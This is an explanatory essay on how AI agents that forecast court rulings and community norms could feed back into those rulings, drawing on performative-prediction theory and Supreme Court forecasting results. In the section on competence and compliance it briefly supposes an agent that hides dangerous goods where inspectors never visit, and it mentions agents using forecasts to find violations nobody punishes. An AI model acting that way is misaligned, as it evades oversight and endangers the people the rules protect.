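# How AI agents that predict a community's rulings and norms could change them

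## What AI agents predict when they predict a community's judgment

Every community judges some conduct acceptable and some wrong. Courts do this in rulings, regulators through guidance and fines, website moderators by removing posts, and friends by going quiet when someone oversteps. An AI agent, a system that takes a general instruction and then plans and acts on its own, has to predict these judgments to keep its owner out of trouble. If many agents act on such predictions, they might also change the judgments, by changing which disputes arise, which of them reach court and what people consider normal in the meantime. Most of the direct evidence is about a narrower subject, people who use chatbots to draft court filings. Work on autonomous agents that predict rulings and act on the predictions is so far mainly theoretical.

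Suppose an agent buys goods for a large retailer, and its instructions mention price, quality and punctual delivery. A long-standing supplier is accused of tax evasion, and the agent must decide whether to keep ordering. If the accusation comes from a crowd on social media, customers might see dropping the supplier as prudent, or as joining a mob. If a lower court has ruled against the supplier and an appeal is pending, continuing to buy might look like indifference to the law, while cancelling might breach the supply contract. If the supplier has only voiced political support for people who refuse to pay taxes, dropping it might look like punishing an opinion.

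The tax code is little help here because it covers what the supplier owes, not what a retailer may decently do about a supplier who might not have paid. For each option, the agent needs to predict how the relevant community would classify the choice and whether anyone would act on that view. Longer instructions would help only a little, since no retailer can foresee every such case, and the outside norms that people fall back on when their instructions don't cover a case also have gaps.

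### Labels, and the people who act on them

This way of putting the problem is based on the theory in *What is Law?* (2011), where Hadfield and Weingast asked how a group could keep order with no police and no state. In their model, one seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, who pay in advance. The seller sometimes gets a chance to save money by performing badly, and a buyer can respond only by not buying for a while.

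A boycott by one buyer can be too weak to deter a seller from cheating. Suppose the price is 100, honest performance costs the seller 55, and the seller values next period's profit at nine tenths of this period's. Cheating one buyer saves 55. Losing that buyer's next order costs 40.5, which is nine tenths of the 45 the seller would have earned on it, so the seller cheats. If two buyers would boycott, cheating one of them costs the seller 81 in lost orders, so the seller performs honestly. In general, with price P, cost of honest performance c and discount factor δ, two boycotters are enough to deter cheating and one is not when δP/(1+δ) < c < 2δP/(1+2δ).

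So the buyer who suffered no harm has to join in, but there are two obstacles. The first is that the buyers disagree about what counts as cheating. A buyer who keeps almost no inventory may regard a two-day delay as a breach, while the other would hardly notice it. Neither buyer knows the other's standards well enough to predict them. The seller doesn't either, so it could not avoid committing a breach even if it wanted to. Hadfield and Weingast solve this with a third party that publicly labels each performance wrongful or not wrongful, and that needs no enforcement power. Their examples include the English common law, a merchants' guild and village customs as stated by the elders.

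The second obstacle is that boycotting costs the boycotter money, and by then the harm is done. In the model, buyers join a boycott to show the others that the shared labels still serve their interests. Sitting out reveals that the labels don't, so everyone stops expecting boycotts and the seller cheats freely from then on. People therefore punish to keep the arrangement alive, but only while the public labels match their private sense of wrong often enough to justify the expense. Several features that philosophers associate with the rule of law follow from this. Labels have to be stable, for example, because otherwise punishing today gives no information about tomorrow's benefits, and the process has to be open so that people with unusual circumstances can get their complaints counted.

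This shows only that order of this kind is possible when there are two buyers and both are indispensable. In a crowd of thousands, the others would learn much less from one abstention, and the incentive to punish would presumably be weaker.

Two features of the set-up are important for AI agents. First, the institution rules only on performances that a buyer complains about, so its decisions depend on which cases people bring to it. Second, nobody sees its full reasoning, so even without AI, the parties must use past decisions and some general statements to predict how it would label a new case.

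This account starts from labels rather than rules or norms because a rule already combines a label with an expectation that something unpleasant follows a breach. A theory meant to explain why rules hold can't assume them at the start. Separating the two parts also allows for cases where the label exists without the expectation, such as a prohibition that everybody knows and nobody enforces. The label does have to express an evaluation. In Hadfield and Weingast's example, saying that a pricing strategy will probably drive out competitors only describes it, whereas calling it illegal monopolisation classifies it normatively. An agent's forecast is a descriptive claim about a normative label, so the agent can be right that a community will condemn something even if the community is wrong to condemn it.

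The term "classification institution" covers anything that produces the shared labels, from a supreme court to a custom. Hadfield and Weingast reserve the word "legal" for order in which an identifiable body deliberately chooses the labels, but custom can produce them too. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people honking at a driver who refuses to let others merge on the highway. No authority tells them to honk, yet everyone in the group could state the norm.

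### Competence and compliance

In 2026 Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell defined normative competence as the computational ability to detect social sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that drew them, and adjust later actions accordingly. In their account, a competent agent can tell how norms are changing as well as what the current rules are. The retailer's agent, for example, would notice if customers were losing patience with tax avoiders before any court or trade body had said so.

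They distinguish this competence from normative compliance, which means following the community's labels even where a violation would probably go unpunished. An agent that works out which warehouse the inspectors never visit, and stores the dangerous goods there, is competent but not compliant. An agent can also try to comply but lack competence, for example by dropping an innocent supplier because it has misread what people expect.

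The proposed measures differ accordingly. The measure of competence compares the agent's results with those of an agent that knew the community's labels and penalties from the start. Some shortfall may be unavoidable, because an agent can discover some rules only by breaking them and being punished. The measure of compliance is how many more punishable acts the agent commits than it would if it followed the established norms, including acts that nobody detects.

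The earlier definition in Sarkar and colleagues combined the capacity to recognise norms with the incentive to comply and to punish. Their experiment mostly concerns recognition, though. They put a newcomer built on a language model into a fruit-harvesting game where one or more institutions announced which harvesting was acceptable. The newcomer had to work out which institution, if any, the other players obeyed. Agents with a component designed for this task found the authoritative institution faster than agents without it, and were better at ignoring one that nobody followed. The other players ran on fixed programs, so nothing the newcomer did could change the norm it was learning. The result is evidence that such agents can recognise a community's norms, but the experiment did not test what happens when the community reacts to the agent.

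### Whether law is itself a prediction

Lawyers debated predictions of court rulings long before machines could make them. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Holmes defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious." He suggested that we see the law clearly when we view it as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for morality but wants to stay out of jail. To the bad man, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does certain things. He sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount unless one of them has some further consequence. Such a person can predict rulings well and still choose to break the law.

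Holmes also describes how lawyers predict what a court will do, and much of the skill lies in knowing which facts to discard. For example, a lawyer leaves out that the client wore a white hat when making the contract, because the court will act the same way regardless of the hat.

The classic objection to treating law as prediction comes from the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he grants that predictable punishment is an important aspect of legal rules but denies that it is the whole of them. A judge who punishes an offender takes the rule as a guide and the breach as the reason for the punishment. A spectator might treat the rule as a sign of what judges are likely to do, but this doesn't help the judge decide. If law were only a forecast of the judge's decision, a judge in doubt would have nothing to consult,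 since any decision would make the forecast true. The same goes for a neighbour who tells someone off for breaking an unwritten norm. Finnis, a later philosopher of law, reads this passage as Hart's answer to the "realists", who reduced law to prediction.

In the later chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart compares a court with the official scorer of a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but it does not change the scoring rule, and the scorer can apply that rule wrongly. The players' own statements about the score could be mere predictions of the scorer's rulings only in a different game, where the score is whatever the scorer chooses.

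Hart concedes that an adviser can often offer only a guarded prediction in doubtful cases. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Still, he thinks predictions of rulings succeed because judges treat rules as standards, much as one can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally because the player accepts the rules of chess.

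For AI agents, the two positions are more compatible than their history suggests. Holmes was describing the position of clients and their advisers, which is also the position of the retailer's agent, while Hart was describing that of judges. Hart's point still matters for what the agent should forecast, because a system that tallied past outcomes without understanding the reasons judges accept would do well in settled areas but badly as soon as a new kind of case came up. His objection would also become urgent if judges started to follow the forecasts when deciding cases.

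### How the forecasts come back

Put these pieces together and a loop appears. It has four steps, which the retailer's case can illustrate.

1. Labels train predictions. Agents learn from past judgments, regulators' notices, news reports and the visible reactions of customers. (Some proposals would add digital bodies that agents could query directly.)
2. Predictions guide conduct and claims. Buying agents that expect disapproval drop accused suppliers. The suppliers' agents estimate whether a court would call the cancellation a breach, and they sue, settle or give up accordingly.
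3. Conduct and claims change what the institution sees. Where both sides' agents make the same confident forecast, the parties have little reason to go to trial, so the court hears a peculiar remainder. Meanwhile hardly any retailer still buys from a supplier under accusation.
4. The institution issues new labels. A judge who must decide whether it was reasonable to cancel on a mere accusation looks, in part, at what retailers do, and finds that nearly all of them cancel. The judgment joins the material from which later agents learn.

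The fourth step is the most open to doubt, because courts do not simply ratify whatever people do. But common practice can still influence their rulings. Holmes observed that judges can always read an unstated condition into a contract, and that one reason they do so is a belief about the practice of the community or of a class within it. Hart adds that the law often uses variable standards such as "reasonable care", which leave people to weigh the competing considerations themselves until a court corrects them. A court's rulings, unlike a scorer's, also serve as precedents, which later judges must either follow or explain departing from. Where a statute settles the matter, however, the judge can ignore the habits of ten thousand retailers. The loop therefore has the most room to operate where the rules are uncertain, which is also where agents most need forecasts.

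The feedback loop is even tighter for custom. If the only evidence of a norm is what people do and what they punish, then AI agents that act and punish produce evidence of the norm themselves.

Clients have always acted on their lawyers' forecasts, and courts have always ruled on the disputes that resulted. AI agents may increase the number of people acting on the same forecast. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 retailers would drop a supplier over an accusation alone. If one more retailer's agent decides to do so, the share rises from 30 percent to 30.01 percent, and no judge or customer will notice. Now suppose that a representative half of the retailers hand the decision to the same model, and it predicts that the public disapproves of keeping accused suppliers. All 5,000 drop them, along with 1,500 of the other retailers, and the share rises to 65 percent. Dropping accused suppliers is now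 normal practice, even if the model was initially wrong about the public.

The figures are invented, and they assume that the agents err in the same direction. If millions of agents made unrelated errors, those errors would partly cancel out. A single agent can also matter if its owner is a party in a leading case, but individual human litigants have always been able to have that kind of influence. Economists and computer scientists have formal models of when such a loop stabilizes and when its effects keep growing.

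There are roughly four views on how agents that predict a community's judgments could affect its institutions and rules. One is that institutions become steadier, because agents that predict well avoid what the community condemns and help to penalise those who don't. Another is that the rules stop changing, because agents trained on past judgments no longer produce the unusual conduct and test cases through which rules change. A third is that courts receive more cases than they can handle, because cheap forecasts and drafting make many more claims worth bringing. The last is that the rules shift, because what the agents do becomes the practice on which later rulings and customs are based, whether or not anyone chose the direction.

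## How a prediction can change the thing it predicts

All four views depend on how a forecast affects what it predicts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later co-founded game theory, wrote a thesis arguing that economic theory and statistics could not deliver valid economic forecasts. His reason, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*, was that people act on a forecast if it has enough authority and reach, and their actions change the economy it described. Astronomers don't have this problem, because predicting an eclipse doesn't change when it happens.

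A forecaster might try to allow for people's reaction to the forecast. If a forecast of high wheat prices will make farmers plant more, the forecaster can announce a lower price instead. But the farmers will react to the lower figure too, so the forecaster must adjust it again, and so on. Morgenstern illustrated this regress with Sherlock Holmes fleeing by train to Dover. If his enemy Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. Moriarty can work this out and wait there, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and Moriarty can work that out as well.

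Despite this regress, a correct forecast exists under fairly mild conditions, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed for prices and Herbert Simon showed for elections, both in 1954. In Simon's case, a published poll leads some voters to back the likely winner and others to back the underdog. Let q be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, between 0 and 1, and let R(q) be the share the candidate gets once everyone has read the forecast. The forecast is correct if R(q) = q.

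R(q) is the share of the vote a candidate wins when the published forecast is q. The gap R(q) − q can't be negative at q = 0 or positive at q = 1, because a vote share can't be below 0 or above 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, the gap must be zero for some q from 0 to 1, and that forecast equals the result it produces. (Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several quantities at once.) For example, suppose a candidate would win 52 percent with no poll, and publishing 52 would lower that by two points through sympathy for the underdog. Publishing 51 might lower it by only one point, which would make 51 a stable prediction, one that is still correct after everyone has acted on it.

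The proof doesn't include a method for finding that number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know R, which includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. The correct figure for a trusting public differs from the correct figure for a sceptical one, so a correct forecast might exist without any forecaster ever learning it. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem is about whether a correct forecast exists, and a series of corrections might never reach it. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck read the theorem as meaning that a forecaster who keeps making corrections will eventually catch up with the public, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it.

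In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a richer model of an economy, with many markets and uncertainty, and found that there too a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Grunberg and Modigliani separated private forecasts, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which might. An AI agent reports its forecast only to its owner, but if 5,000 owners receive the same forecast and act on it, the effect is much like that of a published one, although no judge or journalist has seen it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that theorists in the 1950s had in mind one central forecast about the whole economy, whereas a machine-learning model makes separate predictions about individuals, whose many small reactions add up to a large effect.

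### Forecasts that make themselves true

Morgenstern was mainly worried about self-defeating predictions. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the opposite kind in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his best-known example, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. The rumour was false when it started, but afterwards the people who spread it seem to have been right.

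Hospitals now use models whose predictions can help prevent or cause the outcomes they predict. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe models that predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. A high score can prompt extra follow-up care, which keeps the patient at home and makes the prediction false. Other models predict death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Checking these models against outcomes is therefore misleading, because the readmission model looks wrong when it has helped keep a patient out of hospital, and the mortality model looks right partly because doctors acted on its predictions.

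Palacio-Vera attributes the difference to how people respond to what they expect of others. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. Drivers choosing a road are hermits, so a forecast of light traffic tends to defeat itself. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Norms involve both types. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model are trackers, since a boycott works only if the other buyer joins. Someone tempted to break a parking rule might be a hermit, because a street full of illegally parked cars attracts wardens.

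*An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, is the best-known study of a theory that changed its own subject. It traces the history of a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published the theory in 1973, the year a new options exchange opened in Chicago. At first, prices there often differed a good deal from the formula's. Traders then began carrying printed sheets of the formula's prices onto the trading floor, buying options that looked cheap by comparison and selling those that looked expensive, and market prices moved closer to the formula's. After the crash of October 1987, the fit got worse again and stayed worse.

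This evidence is historical, so it can't fully separate the formula's influence from that of cheaper trading in the same years. The comparison with law is also loose. Traders made money by closing the gap between price and formula, but nobody makes money in the same way by bringing a judge's ruling into line with a forecast. Out-of-court settlements are a closer match, because the two sides bargain over a price and a shared forecast can set it.

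### A feared penalty

An example shows why the strength of the reaction matters. Delivery firms in a town sometimes park their vans on the pavement, and wardens fine 40 percent of the vans that do. The firms start to use AI agents that predict the chance of a fine. When the agents predict a high chance, fewer vans park on the pavement, residents complain less, and the council moves its wardens elsewhere. A van that still parks there is less likely to be fined. When the agents predict a low chance, more vans park on the pavement, residents complain more, and the council sends the wardens back.

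Let q be the predicted rate of punishment and s the share of firms that use the predictor. Suppose the true rate is

0.4 − 2s(q − 0.4),

where anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. After each round the developer retrains the model, which then predicts whatever rate it has just observed. The first prediction is 0.5, which is slightly too high.

| Round | True rate when s = 0.2 | True rate when s = 0.8 |
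|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.416 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.394 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.403 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.399 | 0 |

When a fifth of the firms use the predictor, the rate settles at 0.4. When four fifths use it, the rate swings between 0 and 1 forever, and from the fourth round on the model is as wrong as possible.

The feedback strength, which is how far the true rate moves when the prediction moves by one unit, is 2s. Each round multiplies the model's distance from 0.4 by 2s and flips its sign. If s is below 0.5, the distance shrinks. If s is exactly 0.5, the rate alternates between 0.3 and 0.5, and if s is higher, the swings grow until they hit the limits. A prediction of 0.4 would be correct in all these cases, so Grunberg and Modigliani's correct forecast exists throughout the right-hand column, but retraining drives the model away from it.

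Residents might instead react in the opposite way, reporting a van only when they expect a fine. If they consult the same predictor, the true rate is 0.4 + 2s(q − 0.4). With s = 0.8, a first prediction of 0.5 leads to 0.56, 0.656, 0.81 and then 1, while a first prediction of 0.3 leads to 0.24, 0.144 and then 0. The rate stays at 1 or 0 once it gets there. A small initial error therefore determines whether the town always punishes pavement parking or never does, and the model's predictions are correct from then on.

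The figures are invented, but the contrast between the two versions applies generally. Self-defeating predictions produce errors that someone can notice and fix, but self-fulfilling ones might produce none, so checking a model's accuracy would not reveal how it had affected the community.

### When retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a general theory of such loops for machine learning. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative" utterance such as "I promise" does something in the world instead of describing it (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). A performative effect is a change that a prediction causes in the outcome it predicts. Economists and philosophers had long discussed such effects under the name reflexivity.

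Machine learning normally assumes that the cases a model will meet come from the same fixed distribution as its training data. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people act on that model's predictions. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z. The performative risk is the average loss on the cases that the model itself brings about:

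PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model can be the best in two senses. A stable model does at least as well as any alternative on the data it has produced. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, where each alternative is judged on the different data it would have produced.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same example works with legal claims. Suppose that without any forecasts, strong claims succeed 70 percent of the time and weak ones 30 percent. For each point the forecast is above or below 50 percent, the true rate rises or falls by a fifth of a point. The stable model predicts 75 and 25 percent, which match the rates that result. But the model with the lowest squared error predicts about 83 and 17 percent, even though the true rates are then about 77 and 23. Its exaggerated forecasts reduce the error because they push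 the true rates closer to 0 or 100 percent, which makes outcomes easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 with the stable model to 0.183. The gain is small here, but it gives a developer who cares only about accuracy a reason to steer outcomes.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality, because checking it requires only current data, whereas optimality depends on what would have happened under models that nobody deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at a stable point don't contradict the model.

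The central theorem concerns repeated retraining, where the developer fits the best model to the data that the previous model produced, deploys it, and starts again. This converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the distribution of cases can move when the parameters move by one unit. β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards away from its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the parking example with squared error, β equals γ and ε is 2s, so the theorem requires s < 0.5, the same threshold calculated directly above.

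Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. One of their examples has no stable model. In parking terms, the wardens fine every van when the model predicts a rate below one half, and none otherwise. Retraining then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem doesn't apply here, because the response jumps at one half. The best available prediction is one half, which is still wrong because the wardens then fine no vans.

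Using older data makes the predictions swing less. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining converges for a broader class of problems if it also draws on data from earlier rounds. In the parking example with s = 0.8, a model that predicts the average of all the rates observed so far starts at 0.5 and then predicts 0.24, 0.448, 0.406 and 0.402. Systems that predict rulings can learn from decades of judgments, so they might avoid large swings even with many users, but they would be slow to adjust when the law had really changed.

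All this describes what happens if people react to a prediction in a given way, but someone still has to measure how they react. Even in their credit-scoring test, which used real data about borrowers, Perdomo and colleagues specified the response to the model themselves.

### Several predictors at once

AI agents run on models from different companies. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to several predictors whose data depend on everyone's predictions. One of its examples is mapping apps that forecast travel times on the same roads and whose combined recommendations determine the traffic. The paper uses a measure of how strongly each predictor's training problem reacts to the joint predictions. If the squares of these measures add up to less than 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and repeated retraining converges to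 it. Otherwise a stable equilibrium might not exist.

Competition between companies doesn't prevent the swings in the parking example. If the users are divided equally among ten rival models that retrain at the same time on the same record of fines, all ten predict the same rate after one round. Together they then behave like a single model, and Narang and colleagues' condition again reduces to s < 0.5. The swings depend on the total share of firms acting on forecasts learned from the same record. Staggered retraining would help. When two models take turns, the swings die out even at s = 0.8, though slowly.

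Narang and colleagues also distinguish a stable equilibrium from a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant could do better by changing only its own choice. At a stable equilibrium, each company treats the data as fixed. A company that realised its model was shaping the data could often lower its error by changing its predictions, so the stable equilibrium might last only as long as the companies ignore their influence on the data.

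Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that things can get worse than a regular swing. In their model, many agents predict the same outcome, and each prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, in proportion to that agent's influence. The agents adjust their models a little each round rather than retraining from scratch, and the size of the adjustment depends on a learning rate. If the learning rates are small enough for a given amount of influence, then under some technical conditions the agents converge to the stable point, which is also optimal in this model.

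If the learning rate is held fixed while the agents' total influence grows, the system becomes chaotic once that influence exceeds a "carrying capacity". The paper proves this for models with two features. Chaotic here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. The system also has cycles of every length. Because the threshold applies to total influence, one very powerful predictor or many weak ones can cause chaos. In a simulation with a learning rate of 0.05 and a total influence of 14, the predictions varied irregularly and never settled at the stable value of 0.7. They did settle there when the learning rate was low enough.

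A total influence of 14 means that when all the predictions move by one unit, the outcome moves by 14. In the parking example, total influence can't exceed 2, even if every firm uses the predictor. Piliouras and Yu also assume that each additional agent adds to the total, which makes sense for hedge funds bringing new money into a market but less sense for a court, where another forecasting tool may just take users from the others. Cycles of strict and lax enforcement are therefore plausible, but chaos in the technical sense looks like a remote possibility for legal institutions.

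### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

The theorems so far require people's reactions to predictions to be continuous, and most also require them to be weak. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, dropped both requirements by pursuing a weaker goal, calibration, instead of a stable model found through retraining. Calibration means, for example, that an event happens in 30 percent of the cases where the forecaster gives it a 30 percent chance. Perdomo proved that a predictor can always be calibrated to any desired precision, however strangely people react to the forecasts, and that it can be calibrated within many subgroups at once.

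The construction starts from existing algorithms that keep their forecasts calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before picking the outcome. The forecaster runs such an algorithm for many rounds and saves the prediction rule from each round. The final predictor picks one of the saved rules at random for every new case. Picking at random removes the need for continuity, because a mixture of forecasts can be right on average in cases where no single forecast is.

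Perdomo also shows that this answer to Morgenstern can be of little use. Suppose that whenever the forecast p is at most 0.5, the event happens with probability p + 0.01, and whenever p is higher, it happens with probability p − 0.01. No fixed forecast is correct. A predictor that picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is correct on average, and it also passes, almost perfectly, every test that varies continuously with the forecast. Yet this calibrated predictor has a squared error of about 0.25, roughly the worst possible in this example. That is the same error as for guessing a fair coin, so the predictor explains none of the variation in outcomes. A constant forecast of 0 would make the event happen only 1 percent of the time, with a squared error of 0.01, and a constant forecast of 1 would make it happen 99 percent of the time, with the same error.

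A good calibration record in legal forecasting is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A tool could predict a 50 percent chance of winning for every claimant and be right about the average because its own influence keeps the win rate near that level. Accuracy also gives no reason to prefer a world where such claims nearly always win over one where they nearly always lose, since both are equally predictable.

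The word "always" has limits, too, because Perdomo assumes that forecasts change the outcomes of cases but not the mix of cases, and that the reaction to a given forecast stays the same throughout. Forecasts of rulings would probably change the mix as well.

### Where courts and norms fit badly

The most serious mismatch between the basic theory and courts is memory. In the theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. Some extensions include memory, but the convergence results above don't use them. In courts, earlier rulings carry forward as precedent. The rate in the parking example can swing from 1 back to 0 because nothing is left over from the strict year. If a court held during that year that parking on the pavement is negligent, the ruling would still be there when the next model predicted leniency and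 the vans returned, so a temporary overshoot could become a lasting rule.

Missing data is another problem. Retraining depends on the developer seeing the outcomes the last model produced, but if every firm expects a fine and keeps its vans off the pavement, there are no cases to learn from. The developer can then only guess at the "true rate". Fybish and Susnjak describe a milder form of this in banking, where a lender's later data may cover only the loans that its earlier model led it to approve. Rulings are an even smaller selection, since they leave out every dispute that settles.

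Legal reactions also tend to change in jumps. A lawyer may take a case only if its chance of success is above some figure, much as the school counsellors in Perdomo's paper give extra attention to students below a cut-off. A single appeal can reverse the treatment of a whole class of conduct in a day. An appeal court that decides three cases of some kind in a decade can only produce success rates of 0, a third, two thirds or 1, so a smooth curve describes them poorly. The mathematics suits thousands of parking fines or deleted posts much better than leading cases.

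Timing is also a problem. In the theoretical models, people act, outcomes arrive and the developer then retrains. But a lawsuit can take years, and the parties may have replaced their agents several times before the judgment. The feedback then reaches agents that had no part in causing the dispute, and any correction takes longer.

Finally, the theory treats the reaction as a fixed function, but officials can change how they react. A judge who learns that firms are counting on leniency might make an example of one, or might start to follow the forecasts. Hart argued that judges treat rules as reasons, and a judge who decides on the merits and ignores the forecasts weakens the loop at its last step. Customs have no such official, and many of the people who uphold them are trackers, so the self-fulfilling version of the parking example may describe informal norms better than it describes courts.

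## The view that accurate prediction makes institutions steadier

When people react only mildly to forecasts, the feedback loop between forecasts and rulings stabilizes. Optimists about legal prediction expect the result to be an improvement, with fewer breaches and fewer lawsuits. People who can foresee a ruling against them have a reason to avoid the conduct that would lead to it, and if both sides of a disagreement foresee the same ruling, they have little left to dispute.

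### Foreseeing the label

A ruling affects conduct mostly through people who had no part in the case. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) points out that a judgment that imposes liability for some kind of carelessness prevents accidents only if others expect to be liable too and take precautions. Many people break the law because they don't know what it requires. An AI agent that predicts how a court would view each contract or delivery could tell them before they do.

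Agents could also follow the law themselves. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) note that legal scholars used to imagine translating a few laws into code, whereas current models can read and reason about laws as written. They propose that agents have their own legal duties, about as broad as people's. Being able to predict rulings would not be enough to make an agent comply, since Holmes's bad man could use the same predictions to find violations that nobody punishes.

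Better prediction would also help punishment deter cheating. In Hadfield and Weingast's example, the seller saves 55 by cheating a buyer and loses 40.5 for each of the two buyers who then boycotts. Suppose, going beyond their model, that buyers sometimes misread the public labels. Each buyer boycotts with probability h after a real breach and, by mistake, with probability f after honest performance. Cheating then costs the seller on average 81(h − f) more in lost orders than honesty does, so the seller stays honest only if h − f is above about 0.68. With the same labels and penalty, if buyers read the label correctly 80 percent of the time, h − f is 0.6, the extra loss is 48.6, and the seller cheats. If they read it correctly 95 percent of the time, the extra loss is 72.9 and the seller performs honestly.

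Steadiness in this sense doesn't require rules that never change. A legislature can make seat belts compulsory without much confusion if drivers and police quickly learn the new label, and agents might learn it within hours. (Whether courts would still get the disputes through which they change the law is a separate worry.)

Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, made the most ambitious version of this argument in 2016. He described a "legal singularity", after which the law would be functionally complete. People could still disagree about the facts, but once they agreed on them, the legal consequences would be clear to everyone. The written rules might still have gaps, but people could forecast well enough how a court would fill them.

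Samuel Becher and Alarie apply similar ideas to AI agents in "Legal Order in the Age of AI Agents". According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that agents could give ordinary people access to legal knowledge and flag legal risks before harm occurs, so lawyers would do more prevention and less litigation. They also foresee "algorithmic constitutionalism", in which AI systems embed and enforce constitutional norms. This goes well beyond forecasting a ruling and leaving the label to the court, because an agent that enforces its own reading of a constitution has become part of the classification institution. Becher and Alarie think design choices will determine whether such agents serve the public.

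### How good the forecasts are

Researchers have tested legal forecasting most often on the US Supreme Court, which in recent terms has decided 50 to 60 argued cases a year and reversed the lower court in most of them. Stiglitz further trained an open-weight language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on the terms from 2010 to 2023. The model used features of the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument, but no press commentary or information from after the argument. It estimated the probability that each justice would vote to reverse, and simulations combined these probabilities into a forecast for the case. Stiglitz then tested the model on the 2024 term, which was not in the training data.

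| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| The same design without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Human crowd (FantasySCOTUS) | 81% | 76% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

FantasySCOTUS is a website where people compete to predict U.S. Supreme Court decisions. Its players predicted justices' votes more accurately, perhaps because they could read commentary and wait until just before a decision. A forecaster can get more votes right and still get fewer cases right, because one or two justices can decide a case.

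The model got 46 of 56 cases right, or 82 percent, but always predicting reversal would have got 41 right. It identified only 7 of the 15 cases in which the Court affirmed. With so few cases, luck could easily move the score by five points in either direction. The crowd's score also varies, and was 81, 75 and 83 percent in the three previous terms, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS*. One term isn't enough to establish that the model is better than the crowd.

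The model's probabilities are more informative. Their average squared error on votes was 0.17, compared with 0.35 for predicting with certainty that every vote would be to reverse. That benchmark is easy to beat, since giving every vote a 65 percent chance of reversal would score about 0.23. The model was always right in cases where it was at least 75 percent confident, which would matter more than average accuracy to a client deciding whether to settle.

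Rulings can be predictable even when the rules are unclear. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90 percent of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial decisions, but only about two thirds of those decided from March to May. This is probably because the justices divide along familiar ideological lines in the June cases. So Alarie's complete law might not need clear rules, as long as judges behave predictably enough.

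Results from the 2025 term give reasons for caution about that regularity. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all since overtaken by newer models, on every argued case. Much of the models' accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes reflected how the justices usually line up rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

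Human observers also made mistakes that term. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, describes the case of Okello Chatrie, who challenged the police's use of a warrant for cellphone location records. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow such warrants. The justices then ruled 6–3 that acquiring Chatrie's records was a search.

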